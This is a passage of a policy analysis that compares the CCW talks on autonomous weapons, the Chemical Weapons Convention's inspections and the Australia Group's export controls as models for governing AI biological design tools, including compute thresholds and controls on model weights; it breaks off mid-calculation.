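The expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, as its chair later told a UN preparatory meeting. The report included a definition of lethal autonomous weapon systems, which had been one of the main points of dispute. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from the previous December, described such a system as a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention. InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026) quotes similar wording from the agreed version, which specifies that the system attacks with force and without human intervention.

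This definition depends on what a weapon does. It would cover a simple sensor or an advanced AI model if either performed all three functions. The United States argued for this approach in 2024 because progress in the field can make technical criteria obsolete. The 2023 computing threshold for biological models has become outdated in this way.

A functional definition can still leave gaps. Under this one, software that proposes targets for a person to approve would probably not count as an autonomous weapon, even if the person had only seconds to look at each proposal.

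Before the final session, the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) praised the draft for capturing much of the group's discussion. Delegates negotiated late into the last night. According to The Straits Times' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*, the United States wanted more flexibility on human judgment, and Nicole van Rooijen, head of Stop Killer Robots, complained that states had substantially diluted three years of work in the last few hours. Even so, the United States and Russia had accepted a common description of the weapons, which a treaty negotiated without them would not have achieved.

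### Why campaigners want to ban some systems and regulate the rest

Few supporters of a treaty want to prohibit every autonomous weapon. The ICRC wants to ban those that have unpredictable effects or directly target people, and to restrict the rest. Stop Killer Robots also wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people, and any that humans cannot meaningfully control. UN Secretary-General António Guterres would prohibit systems that function without human control or that armed forces cannot use in line with humanitarian law, according to news.at's *UN-Konferenz in Genf entscheidet bis Freitag, wie es bei Killerrobotern weitergeht*.

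There are two sets of rules because some autonomous weapons have widely accepted uses. A warship may carry a gun that shoots down incoming missiles faster than a sailor could react. It fires at objects, usually over open water, and the crew can switch it off. A drone that searches a town for people who match a description is much harder to justify. A ban on all autonomy would prohibit both weapons, and navies would reject it, while rules on use alone might permit both.

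The restrictions could limit where a permitted weapon operates, for how long and against what kinds of target. Humanitarian law already requires armed forces to distinguish civilians from combatants and avoid disproportionate harm to civilians. A treaty would turn those general duties into specific conditions for autonomous weapons and ban weapons that could not meet them.

This approach also does not restrict civilian AI. *Stern* reported in 2021 that it was unclear how far restrictions should go because AI had both military and civilian uses. A rule that applies only to complete weapons avoids much of that difficulty, because a company that makes image-recognition software for cars would not need permission to sell it.

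However, the boundary between the two groups will be hard to apply. Predictability is a matter of degree, and a system that behaves predictably in a desert may not in a city. An inspector can count the submunitions in a shell, but would have to test an autonomous weapon in many settings and perhaps repeat the tests after a software update. A ban on targeting people is easier to state, but the same drone might attack either a vehicle or its driver, depending on its instructions.

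A purpose-based ban combined with managed access would divide biological design tools in a similar way, but it would have to rely much more on regulation than a weapons treaty would. Treaty drafters can leave image-recognition software alone because it does no harm until someone puts it in a weapon, whereas the civilian biology model is itself the source of concern.

### What the Review Conference decided

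CCW members met in Geneva for their Seventh Review Conference on 16–20 November 2026. Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots wanted them to spend one year negotiating a binding protocol that would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate others (Human Rights Watch (2026)). Guterres, who had called in 2023 for a treaty by 2026, asked in a video message for "clear prohibitions and restrictions" (Deen (2026), *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*).

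Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations on autonomous weapons. Four of the seven had belonged to the core group on cluster munitions. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, who chairs the Biological Weapons Convention's Working Group, told the press that technology was moving faster than diplomacy.

The proposal failed. Members agreed only to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). The conference president, Julien Thöni, said some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate" (Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*). The experts will now develop the instrument and recommend its legal form, which could be a binding protocol.

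Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement". She acknowledged that Guterres had wanted more but argued that a binding treaty was still possible (Anews, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026). The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down", and Beatrice Fihn, founder of the advocacy group Lex International, said that members had merely postponed the problem for two years.

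Nakamitsu is right that the mandate goes further than the 2023 mandate, because the experts must now draft an instrument instead of its elements. But Fihn has the better argument on the most important question, which is whether the instrument will be binding. Members worked on a text for three years without deciding this, and they can now do the same for two more. Any country that dislikes the result can still refuse to make it binding in 2028.

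### The states that resisted and their reasons

Most accounts blame Russia first for the failure of UN talks to agree on limits for autonomous weapons. LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), citing *The Guardian*, reports that Russia drew out the talks to prevent tighter limits and that the United States also opposed binding rules. Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026) attributes the failure to Russia alone. Lex International also counts India and Israel among the main opponents of negotiations. Consensus talks produce no roll call, so outsiders depend on what delegates and campaigners choose to tell them.

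American diplomats set out their reasons in earlier rounds. In the United States' *U.S. Supports Continued Substantive Discussion of LAWS in the CCW* (2016), they preferred the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", a standard that a commander could arguably meet by deciding when to launch a weapon, even if nobody controlled it afterwards. They also proposed a non-binding document on how countries should review new weapons. In the United States' *Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2020), they argued that the technology can help armed forces comply with humanitarian law. The following year they said that a non-binding text would clarify what the law requires and encourage responsible behaviour.

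The point about compliance has merit, because banning an autonomous weapon that hit fewer civilians than the alternatives would do harm. But a binding treaty could permit more accurate weapons under conditions, so the point does not explain why those conditions should be voluntary. The *Los Angeles Times* gives a simpler explanation, which is that the leading developers want fewer restrictions.

Russia's foreign ministry said in 2018 that existing international norms were sufficient for autonomous weapons. Supporters of a treaty agree that humanitarian law already applies to these weapons, but they doubt that its general duties are precise enough when the person responsible cannot predict what the weapon will do.

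More surprisingly, LB.ua lists Ukraine among the countries that supported a protocol or were willing to accept one, although both Ukraine and Russia are reportedly testing fleets of autonomous drones. This may mean that a country at war can accept rules that let it keep some of its weapons, unlike the landmine ban, which Ukraine has suspended. However, Ukraine risked little by supporting a proposal that Russia was likely to block.

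### Whether to leave the forum

In 2021, Stop Killer Robots called the CCW process a dead end and already wanted to move the talks elsewhere. Willing states could agree on rules first and then put pressure on the others, as they had with landmines. They could organise their own conference or ask the General Assembly to open negotiations by majority vote. More than 100 states favour a new treaty, according to LB.ua.

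The Assembly would also bring in the roughly one-third of UN members that do not belong to the CCW. It could consider police and border forces as well as armies, since its resolution *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) affirms that human rights law applies to autonomous weapons. The experts' draft, by contrast, included a bracketed phrase that would limit the text to the scope of the CCW.

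The most persuasive reason to leave is time, because governments will find it easier to give up weapons they have not bought than ones their armies rely on. Activists believe that drones have already chosen and struck targets independently in a few places, but Jamaica Gleaner's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* reports that armed forces have not yet adopted such drones widely. Delay would do even more harm with open-weight biological models, because they cannot be recalled once released, whereas an army can retire a drone that a later treaty prohibits.

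The main argument for staying is that a treaty without the United States, Russia, India and Israel would leave out some of the countries most likely to build and use these weapons. Governments that fear Russia would hesitate to accept limits Russia had not accepted, and five of them have just left the landmine treaty for much the same reason. A coalition could also lose the influence it gained in September, when the main opponents had to agree on a definition with everyone else.

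Stigma might influence the absent countries, but there would be less evidence of use than there was for cluster munitions, which leave recognisable fragments and unexploded submunitions. A strike by an autonomous drone can look exactly like one that a pilot directed, and Anews notes that public information does not always establish how far humans were involved in an attack. A government accused of using a banned system could claim that someone had approved the target. Misuse of a downloaded biological model would be even harder to prove.

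Staying in the CCW would not guarantee that the military powers are bound either, because each would have to consent separately to any protocol they let pass by consensus. The realistic benefit of staying is a text that they helped write and might follow or later join, but staying becomes harder to justify if they keep weakening the text and then refuse to make it binding.

Supporters could work on the instrument in Geneva while preparing a General Assembly resolution that would open negotiations if the CCW produced nothing binding by 2028. The Arms Trade Treaty inherited weak compromises. To avoid this, a coalition could draft its own stronger version now and use the consensus text only where the two agree. It would also need to announce its deadline in advance, or opponents could keep it in Geneva by offering another two years of talks.

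## The Chemical Weapons Convention: banning a purpose while industry continues

The Chemical Weapons Convention has to cover civilian industry, whereas a treaty on autonomous weapons can leave most civilian software alone. Factories that make ingredients for plastics, inks and pesticides handle chemicals that can kill people or be used to make poison gas, and no government was willing to close them. The convention therefore bans chemicals based on their intended purpose, and its members let inspectors into ordinary chemical plants to check what happens there.

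Diplomats negotiated the Chemical Weapons Convention in the Conference on Disarmament, which works by consensus. The treaty opened for signature in January 1993 and entered into force in 1997. It created the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) to carry out its rules. TASS's *OPCW kicks off conference in The Hague* puts the treaty's membership at 193 states, four more than the Biological Weapons Convention has.

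### A broad ban and three short lists

Article II of the OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention* defines chemical weapons by their intended purpose, a rule called the general-purpose criterion. It defines a toxic chemical as one that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its action on life processes. Such a chemical, or an ingredient for one, counts as a chemical weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and holds types and amounts that fit that purpose. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, research, medicine, protection against chemical weapons and law enforcement. For example, the convention lets a waterworks hold chlorine to treat water but bans putting that chlorine in a bomb.

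The definition applies to chemicals of any origin, so it would cover a toxin designed by an AI model. Some toxins fall under both this treaty and the biological one, so a protein-design model could design something that both treaties ban. Neither treaty clearly bans the model itself. The chemical treaty's clause on equipment covers only items specifically designed for use with chemical munitions. However, its ban on assistance is wider than the biological treaty's, because members may not help "anyone", including a terrorist group, to break the rules.

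A test of purpose gives inspectors little to look for, so the drafters added three lists of chemicals, called schedules. The schedules determine what companies must report and where inspectors may go, but they "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons". An unlisted chemical, such as the chlorine that Syrian forces dropped on their opponents, is still illegal as a weapon.

The drafters sorted chemicals by how dangerous they are, how close they are to a finished weapon, and how much industry uses them.

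| Category | Peaceful use | Who must declare | Who is open to routine inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1, such as sarin and mustard gas | Little or none | Approved facilities; laboratories making under 100 grams a year are exempt | All declared facilities |
| Schedule 2 | Some, but not in large commercial quantities | Sites above 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne a year, depending on the chemical | Sites above ten times those amounts |
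| Schedule 3, such as phosgene | Often large-scale | Sites making more than 30 tonnes a year | Sites making more than 200 tonnes a year |
| Unscheduled organic chemicals | Very wide | Sites making more than 200 tonnes a year, or 30 tonnes of one containing certain elements | Sites making more than 200 tonnes a year |

A country may hold no more than one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total, for research, medicine or protection, and may transfer them only to another member. The other schedules set no cap on quantity, so companies may produce as much as they can sell. The plants in the last row of the table are included because their versatile equipment makes them relevant even when their products are harmless, according to UK government guidance (2016).

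### A plant that makes 15 tonnes

Manufacturers use thiodiglycol, for example, in inks and dyes, but it can also be used to make mustard gas, and the treaty lists it in Schedule 2. Suppose a plant makes 15 tonnes of it a year.

That is above the one-tonne reporting threshold, so the company must send a declaration to its government, which passes it to the OPCW. The declaration gives the plant's location and capacity, the amounts it made, used, imported and exported, and what the chemical was for. A second declaration covers the coming year's plans. The UK government's guidance for such sites, *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2025), notes that the reporting threshold is a tenth of the inspection threshold. The OPCW therefore learns about many plants that it has no right to inspect routinely.

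This plant also exceeds the ten-tonne threshold for inspections. Inspectors give at least 48 hours' notice, stay no longer than 96 hours unless both sides agree, and come at most twice a year. They may look at the storage areas, the pipes, the outside of the reaction vessels, the control equipment and the waste treatment. They can also read production records and take samples to check for undeclared scheduled chemicals.

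Much of the work is bookkeeping. If nothing has gone missing, then:

opening stock + production + purchases = use + sales + closing stock

Suppose the plant began the year with 2 tonnes, made 15, sold 13, and neither bought nor used any. It should have 4 tonnes left. If inspectors find 3, the manager has to explain where the other tonne went.

A plant making 6 tonnes would have to declare its production but would not face routine inspections, and a plant making half a tonne would not have to declare anything or face routine inspections. The ban would still apply to both. These thresholds suit a threat that comes mainly from states, since armies need chemical weapons in bulk. They are much less useful against a small group making small quantities.

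### An organisation with its own staff

All the treaty's members meet every year, and an Executive Council of 41 of them supervises the work between meetings. A secretariat employs inspectors, which the biological treaty does not have. These inspectors may not take instructions from any government, including their own.

The secretariat can also seek scientific advice without waiting for its members to agree on a mandate. Its head appoints independent scientists to an advisory board and can set up temporary groups on particular questions. One of these groups published OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) in March. Slides from the OPCW (2026) list the group's subgroups on predicting and making chemicals, protecting data, combining data, and simulation. The group also had to consider governance and possible signs of misuse. Members of the biological treaty are still negotiating whether to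 have a comparable source of advice.

Chemical companies helped to shape these arrangements. Industry representatives met officials from more than 60 countries in Canberra in 1989, and some companies opened their plants to trial inspections while diplomats were still drafting the treaty. The companies wanted to protect trade secrets and keep production running. The treaty includes an annex on confidential information and requires inspectors to be as unintrusive as they can while still inspecting effectively. Companies also had a reason to want their own countries to join, because the treaty restricts trade in scheduled chemicals with countries that don't.

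The convention also reserves 16 of the Executive Council's 41 seats for the countries with the largest chemical industries in their regions. A treaty on biological design tools could similarly reserve seats for the main developer countries. Finding a counterpart to the chemical companies would be harder, because universities build most of the tools and no trade association represents their developers.

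### What happens when consensus fails

Members are supposed to decide matters of substance by consensus. If they can't, the chair postpones the vote for 24 hours and tries to broker an agreement. After that, two-thirds of the members present and voting can decide, so a single government can't block a decision.

The most important use of this rule came in June 2018. A joint UN and OPCW investigation had found Syrian government forces responsible for several chemical attacks, but its mandate had lapsed. Russia then vetoed Security Council attempts to start new investigations, according to the Arms Control Association's *OPCW Granted Mandate to Place Blame*. OPCW teams could still establish that someone had used chemical weapons in Syria, but nobody had the job of identifying who.

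Britain proposed giving that job to the OPCW's secretariat, with the support of 30 other countries named in the OPCW's report of the session. Opponents proposed five amendments, all of which failed. SIPRI records the final vote as 82 to 24, with 26 abstentions. Abstentions do not count towards the required two-thirds majority, so 71 votes would have been enough. The organisation therefore gained a new power with the votes of fewer than half of its members, despite Russia's objections.

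The decision, OPCW's *Addressing the Threat from Chemical Weapons Use* (2018), directed the secretariat to identify those behind attacks in Syria. It also let any member investigating an attack on its own territory ask for expert help in finding the culprits. In its first report, in 2020, the new team blamed the Syrian air force for three attacks in March 2017, and in a second report it blamed the air force for another attack in 2018. Members then censured Syria, again by a vote after talks on a consensus text had failed (Arms Control Association, *States Censure Syria for Chemical Weapons Violations*), and suspended its voting rights.

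A drawback of deciding by vote is that a government that keeps losing has less reason to cooperate. Russia and its allies regard the 2018 decision as illegitimate, and Russia has since lost its place on the Executive Council. In the election for the term that began in 2026, it failed for the third time in a row to win a seat, while Ukraine won one with 99 votes, according to *Ukraine elected to Organization for Prohibition of Chemical Weapons*. Even so, voting made it possible to create an investigation team against Russia's wishes, which the biological treaty's members could not have done.

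### Adding chemicals to the schedules

Amending the treaty's main articles is very difficult, because a single vote against an amendment defeats it. The drafters made the schedules easier to change. Any member can propose an addition, which the secretariat evaluates and the Executive Council then recommends or rejects. If the Council supports it and no member objects within 90 days, the change is approved. If a member objects, all the members decide at their next annual meeting, by a two-thirds vote if necessary. An approved change normally takes effect 180 days later for every member, including any that voted against it. Without objections, the process can take about a year.

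In November 2019, members used this procedure to add chemicals for the first time. They added four entries to Schedule 1, including Novichok nerve agents, one of which had poisoned people in Salisbury, England, in March 2018. The entries took effect on 7 June 2020, 27 months after the attack.

The delay did limited harm because the general-purpose criterion already made it illegal to use a Novichok as a weapon, and members had condemned the Salisbury attack in their 2018 decision. The listing added limits on quantity, duties to declare and routine inspections. A treaty that relied on its list alone would not have covered the Salisbury attack. A list of AI models would leave such gaps much more often, since developers release hundreds of new models a year.

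### Syria, Russia and the inspection nobody has requested

The treaty's worst failure was in Syria. A sarin attack on the Ghouta suburbs of Damascus in August 2013 killed more than 1,400 civilians, according to Asharq Al-Awsat, a pan-Arab newspaper. Syria joined the treaty that autumn under American and Russian pressure, declared an arsenal and let inspectors oversee its destruction. Its forces then carried out more chemical attacks, and in 2018 members concluded that Syria must not have declared everything it had.

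They were right, but this was proved only after the government fell. In May 2026 OPCW staff, with the new government's support, found a large quantity of undeclared chemical weapons. Routine inspections could not have revealed these weapons because inspectors checked only what Syria had declared. In August OPCW staff verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs. Syria has handed over more than 100,000 pages of documents and opened sites that inspectors could not previously enter. In the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council*, Britain welcomed the return of Syria's voting rights.

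Britain now calls Russia the gravest threat to the treaty. It blames Russian agents for the Salisbury attack and for poisoning the opposition leader Alexei Navalny, and accuses Russian forces of using riot control agents in Ukraine. The treaty forbids using these agents as a method of warfare. The Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*, delivered in November 2026, also mentions allegations from Sudan, but acknowledges that the treaty has helped to eliminate entire declared stockpiles.

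The treaty has a procedure for finding hidden weapons, called a challenge inspection. Any member can demand one at any site in another member's territory, declared or not. The suspected government may get only 12 hours' warning before inspectors arrive in the country. The Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members, or 31 of the 41, vote within 12 hours to reject the request as frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. The suspected government must provide access, but it can protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons.

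No member has ever requested a challenge inspection. Governments have probably been reluctant to reveal the intelligence behind an accusation, or to give a suspect a public victory if the inspectors find nothing. They may also fear that the accused state would request an inspection of them in return. The possibility of a challenge inspection did not deter Syria from cheating, although supporters can argue that it deters cheating in general. A new treaty could make these inspections politically easier by letting the secretariat start them itself or select some undeclared sites at random.

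### When the stock is a file

Everything the inspectors do at the thiodiglycol plant relies on the chemical having mass. If a manager secretly sells a tonne, the plant has a tonne less and its books no longer balance. Inspectors couldn't use the same equation to detect a secret transfer of a model's weights, because a developer who gives away a copy still has the original.

Shipping records are also less useful for AI tools than for chemicals. Even for chemicals, exporting and importing countries often report different amounts, partly because members disagreed about what "import" and "export" meant. According to a WTO trade handbook, members agreed in 2008 to define them as the physical movement of a chemical from one country's territory to another. A file can reach a user abroad through servers in several countries without passing through customs.

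### What could replace a schedule

States could list capabilities, and the questions the Convention's drafters used to sort chemicals would transfer fairly well. A capability with almost no peaceful use would go in the strictest category, one that vaccine and gene therapy researchers need would go in the middle, and general protein design would go in the least strict. Inspectors would then test a model to determine its category.

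A model's capability is harder to identify than a chemical. Two competent laboratories that test the same sample should both find thiodiglycol, but the result of a model test depends on the tester's skill and on what other software the model can use. A model's capabilities can also change quickly. Chan and colleagues describe how researchers took a model built for drug discovery and got it to list tens of thousands of potentially toxic molecules within hours. A test of its intended function would have put it in the lightest category. Inspectors would therefore have to assess what someone could easily turn a model into, and their conclusions would be easier to dispute than a chemical analysis.

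A list of datasets would be more concrete, because inspectors could look for a listed dataset in a developer's training records without having to predict what the model might do. Some scientists have already proposed sorting biological data into tiers by risk. But it is hard to decide how much data should count. In another study that Chan and colleagues describe, researchers further trained Evo 2 on data from 110 viruses that infect people, and it gained a modest ability to recognise variants of the Covid virus that evade immunity. The added data was tiny compared with the model's original training data. A threshold low enough to cover it would also cover many ordinary virology laboratories, and no amount of data is equivalent to the tonne for chemicals, below which a regulator can safely stop looking.

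### What could replace a declared plant

Three kinds of organisation could take the plant's place in a system of declarations and inspections.

| Who declares | What inspectors could check | What they would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Training records, test results, who can reach the weights | Secret copies, and anything others do with published weights |
| Computing provider | Customers' identities and how much computing they used | What a customer trained, and small jobs run elsewhere |
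| DNA supplier | Orders, customer checks and shipments | Designs that nobody has ordered, and DNA made on benchtop machines |

Developers are the obvious choice, since they know what they trained and why. Inspectors could run their own tests on a model. They could also record its hash, a short code calculated from the model file that changes if the file is altered, and later use it to confirm that the developer was still running the version they tested. This would work for a company that keeps its weights on its own servers. If a developer plans to publish the weights, an inspection is useful only before publication. Because so many tools come from small university groups, an inspectorate would also need an exemption like the one for laboratories that make less than 100 grams. However, small chemical producers pose little military risk, while a small biological model may still be dangerous.

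Computing providers are a weaker substitute. They have buildings, meters and billing records, so they appeal to people who want to regulate the largest AI models. However, a provider can usually see how long a customer used its chips but not what for, and many biological models need too few chips to stand out.

DNA suppliers are the closest equivalent to chemical plants because they have premises, stock and customers, and ship a physical product. Inspectors could compare orders with shipments, check that staff had verified buyers' identities, and place test orders to see whether the company noticed a problem. Thresholds would have to depend on the DNA's sequence rather than its weight, but the routine would be familiar to an OPCW inspector. However, this would regulate only what people make with the models, not the models themselves.

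A system modelled on the chemical one could therefore inspect DNA suppliers, and the few developers that keep powerful models private, under a general ban on hostile use. It would have much less room for error with the models, because anyone who took one copy of the weights would have the whole model and could make unlimited copies, while someone who took a few kilograms from a chemical plant would still be far from having an arsenal.

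## The Australia Group and national export controls on software and model weights

Governments already require licences to export some biological software, and in January 2025 the United States issued a rule that would have extended this requirement to the weights of the most advanced AI models. Each government licenses its own exporters, so these controls don't need international inspectors. Most countries that control biological exports base their lists on those of the Australia Group, a group of supplier countries that coordinates controls on chemical and biological exports.

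### How the Australia Group works

The Australia Group began in 1985, after a United Nations investigation into chemical attacks in the Iran–Iraq war revealed that ingredients and equipment had come from several Western countries. It grew from 15 countries to 42, plus the European Union, and began covering biological weapons in 1991 (Brockmann, *The Australia Group at 40*, 2025). Australia permanently chairs the group and runs its small secretariat. China and Russia are not members.

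The Australia Group is not based on a treaty and cannot grant or refuse export licences. Its members agree on five public lists, which cover ingredients for chemical weapons, chemical manufacturing equipment, biological equipment, human and animal pathogens and toxins, and plant pathogens. Each member government then writes the lists into its own law and decides licence applications itself.

The equipment list includes fermenters that hold 20 litres or more. If a manufacturer in a member country received an order for a 50-litre fermenter from a non-member country, it would normally have to apply for an export licence. Officials would consider who the buyer is, how the buyer plans to use the fermenter, and whether someone might divert it. According to the Public Health Agency of Canada, governments should refuse if they are concerned that a listed item might end up in a weapons programme.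 A government that refuses sends the other members a confidential denial notice. Under the group's "no undercut" policy, a member that receives essentially the same request should consult the first government before approving it, so that a buyer can't try one country after another.

Members also apply catch-all controls, which require a licence for an unlisted item when there is reason to think it will contribute to a weapon. Brockmann reports that many governments prefer to rely on these controls, and on talking to companies and universities, while a technology is still changing quickly.

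Like the Biological Weapons Convention, the Australia Group decides by consensus, but a single refusal does less damage in the Australia Group. Members admit only countries that meet their criteria, and a government whose proposal fails can still control the item under its own law. Members can also adopt changes between meetings through a silence procedure, in which a proposal passes if nobody objects by a set date.

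Changing national law takes longer. *Implementation of Certain Australia Group Decisions* (2024), a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department's export control agency, carried out decisions the earliest of which came from a meeting in Rome in February 2023, 22 months before the rule.

The Australia Group (2026) reports that its members discussed the benefits and risks of AI at their annual meeting in Paris in June. They also updated the control lists but announced no control on AI models. The Strategist's *As AI worsens WMD threat, Australia must lead response* urges members to give AI priority.

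### The software entry of 2021

The nearest precedent is an entry for software that runs DNA synthesisers and assemblers, machines that make strands of DNA and join them together. The US Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a control on this software in November 2020. Australia Group members agreed to add it to their common list at an online meeting in May 2021 and adopted the change by the silence procedure. The US government published its final rule in the Federal Register (2021), its official journal, that October. The process took eleven months, which is fast for an international control.

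The entry covers software only if it meets both of these conditions:

- It is designed for a DNA synthesiser or assembler that the list already controls.
- It is "capable of designing and building functional genetic elements from digital sequence data".

The first condition depends on which machines the list controls, and members have since widened that range. According to Mondaq's *Department of Commerce Expands Export Controls Related to Certain Life Sciences Software*, in 2021 the list covered automated machines designed to make continuous DNA of more than 1,500 letters with an error rate below 5%. The Australia Group's *Control List of Dual-Use Biological Equipment and Related Technology and Software* (2025) lowers the length to 500 letters and removes the error-rate criterion. Software for many more machines may now need a licence, although the wording of the software entry has not changed.

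The Bureau controlled this software out of concern that someone could use it to make a pathogen or toxin without first obtaining controlled genetic material. One respondent to the proposal added that people might tamper with the software to bypass screening built into a benchtop machine.

Most biological design tools fail the first condition because they were not designed for a synthesiser. Evo 2, for example, can write the sequence of a functional genetic element, but it only produces a file, and the machine that makes the DNA runs other software. The entry therefore controls software that turns a digital design into DNA but omits most models that produce the design. A company that built a genome model into the operating software of a listed machine might need a licence for the combined product.

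One respondent objected to the words "capable of" because an exporter might not know about an ability that the software's designers never intended. The Bureau replied that a control limited to software designed to generate pathogens and toxins would have been "far too narrow". The same argument would arise over AI models. Few developers build a model to make pathogens, so a rule based on intended purpose would miss the general models that cause the most concern. A rule based on capability would cover them, but developers would have to find out what their models could do before exporting them.

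That burden was small in 2021 because the first condition limited the control to software for a few kinds of machine. The Bureau expected only about 15 extra licence applications. A capability rule without such a limit could require tests of more than a thousand biological tools, many from university groups with nobody to run them.

### Whether weights fit the rest of the list

Model weights do not clearly count as software under the Australia Group's definitions, which define software as programs and a program as a sequence of instructions that a computer can carry out. Weights are numbers that a program reads, so a lawyer could argue that only the code that runs a model is software.

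The "technology" category is more promising for controlling model weights. The list defines technology as specific information necessary to develop, produce or use a product, and its examples of technical data include "models, formulae, tables". Members control technology directly associated with a listed pathogen, toxin or machine, including electronic transfers. If a company privately trained a model to design variants of a listed virus, a government could reasonably argue that the weights contained such information. A general genome model fits the definition much less easily, because nobody needs it to produce any particular pathogen.

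An exporter may need a licence to send some of the designs a model has generated abroad, even if exporting the model's weights requires none. Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025) point out in *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* that a model trained entirely on public data can combine it into something no single source contains, which American law may treat as new controlled information.

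### American controls since January 2025

The Biden administration issued two relevant rules in its final days. One concerned the laboratory instruments that produce data for AI. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Controls to Address National Security Risks Related to Biotechnology* (2025) announced it on 15 January, and it took effect the next day. It covers two kinds of instrument:

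- advanced flow cytometers and cell sorters, which measure or separate individual cells, if they have at least 26 detectors or channels or are specially designed for spectral analysis
- certain mass spectrometers specially designed to study whole proteins

WilmerHale's *BIS Increases Export Controls on Key Biotech Equipment* (2025) quotes the US Bureau of Industry and Security's view that the controlled laboratory instruments are "highly suitable for generating large, detailed biological datasets". Exporters need a licence for most destinations outside a group of mainly allied countries, according to PolicyRisk's *Feds Crack Down on Lab Equipment Over Bioweapon Fears*. The rule also covers the technology for developing or making the instruments.

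The rule makes sense if data limits biological models more than computing power does, as Epoch AI believes. But it would take a long time to affect anyone's models, because a foreign developer could still download the large public databases, use instruments it already owned, or buy from a manufacturer in another country. Also, most buyers of these instruments use them for ordinary medical research.

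The other rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, was broader. It mainly concerned exports of advanced AI chips, but it also created entry 4E091 for the unpublished weights of certain models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations.

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the framework. That month the Trump administration announced that it would rescind and replace the framework, and told enforcement officers not to apply it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. The 2021 entry was again the American export control closest to AI biological design.

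| American measure | What it covers | Does it cover a typical design tool? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software entry 2D352 (2021) | Certain software designed for listed DNA machines | No | Based on an entry still in the Australia Group's list of October 2025 |
| Executive order (2023) | Reports on biological models trained with more than 10²³ operations | Only the largest | Revoked in January 2025 |
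| Instrument entry 3A069 (2025) | Certain cell analysers and mass spectrometers | No, but it may limit new data | Took effect on 16 January 2025 |
| Weights entry 4E091 (2025) | Closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations | No | Enforcement dropped in May 2025 |

The executive order required developers to report to the government but not to obtain a licence. *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard* (2026), a short paper from a research hackathon, found that revoking the order left no equivalent measure for biosecurity.

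### Why published weights fall outside

Entry 4E091 did not apply to open-weight models, as Akin's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* notes. This exclusion follows a much older principle of export control. American dual-use rules exclude "published" information and fundamental research. The Australia Group similarly exempts software and technology "in the public domain", which it defines as available "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". A model can be in the public domain in this sense even if its developer keeps the copyright.

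This exemption could have odd results for AI models. If a government put the weights of a genome model on its control list, the developer might need a licence to email them privately to one laboratory abroad. It would not need one to post the same file for everyone, although that laboratory and many less reputable users could then download it.

Managed access could also put a careful developer at a disadvantage. A developer that forbids vetted users from sharing its model has restricted dissemination, so the exemption does not apply. The developer might then need a licence for each foreign user, while a competitor that published its weights would need none. A badly designed control on weights could therefore encourage open release.

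It makes sense to exempt published information, because licensing officials assess particular recipients and anyone can download a public file. Scientists could also hardly publish papers if every foreign reader needed approval. A government that blocked the release of a model's weights would be restricting publication at home, which is a much larger step than controlling a shipment and, in the United States, raises constitutional questions about free speech.

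Governments can narrow the exemption for published material, however. In 2020 the US Commerce Department excluded certain computer files for making firearms, so files that are ready to load into a machine such as a 3D printer remain controlled even if someone posts them online. A similar exception could require developers to get permission before publishing the weights of a small class of biological models that had produced alarming test results, but developers in countries without the rule could still publish.

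### What a compute threshold would have caught

The two American thresholds, 10²⁶ for weights and 10²³ for biological models, give very different results for Evo 2. A common formula estimates the computation needed to train a model:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers in the weights, and tokens are the units of training data, which in Evo 2 are single letters of DNA. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the weights, which gives the six in the formula.

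Evo 2 has 40 billion parameters, and its developers trained it on about 9.3 trillion tokens:

6 × 40 billion × 9.3 trillion ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations

These figures agree well with independent accounts. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan* gives the same number of parameters and 2.25 × 10²⁴ operations. That total implies about 9.4 trillion tokens, close to the nine trillion letters that Chan and colleagues report.

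The weights control's threshold of 10²⁶ was set for general language models, and even the largest biological models fall below it. Evo 2 was about 45 times below it, though about 22 times above the threshold in the executive order. Evo 2's open weights would have exempted it from the weights control anyway. ESM3 Large, a commercial protein model, is closed, but the Johns Hopkins Center describes it as half the size of Evo 2, so it too would have been far below 10²⁶.

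The lower threshold would still have missed smaller models such as RoseTTAFold, and the further training that turns a general model into a specialised one. King's team gave its models about 15,000 relatives of a phage with 5,400 letters, or roughly 81 million letters in total. Running a model of Evo 2's size through that much data once would take:

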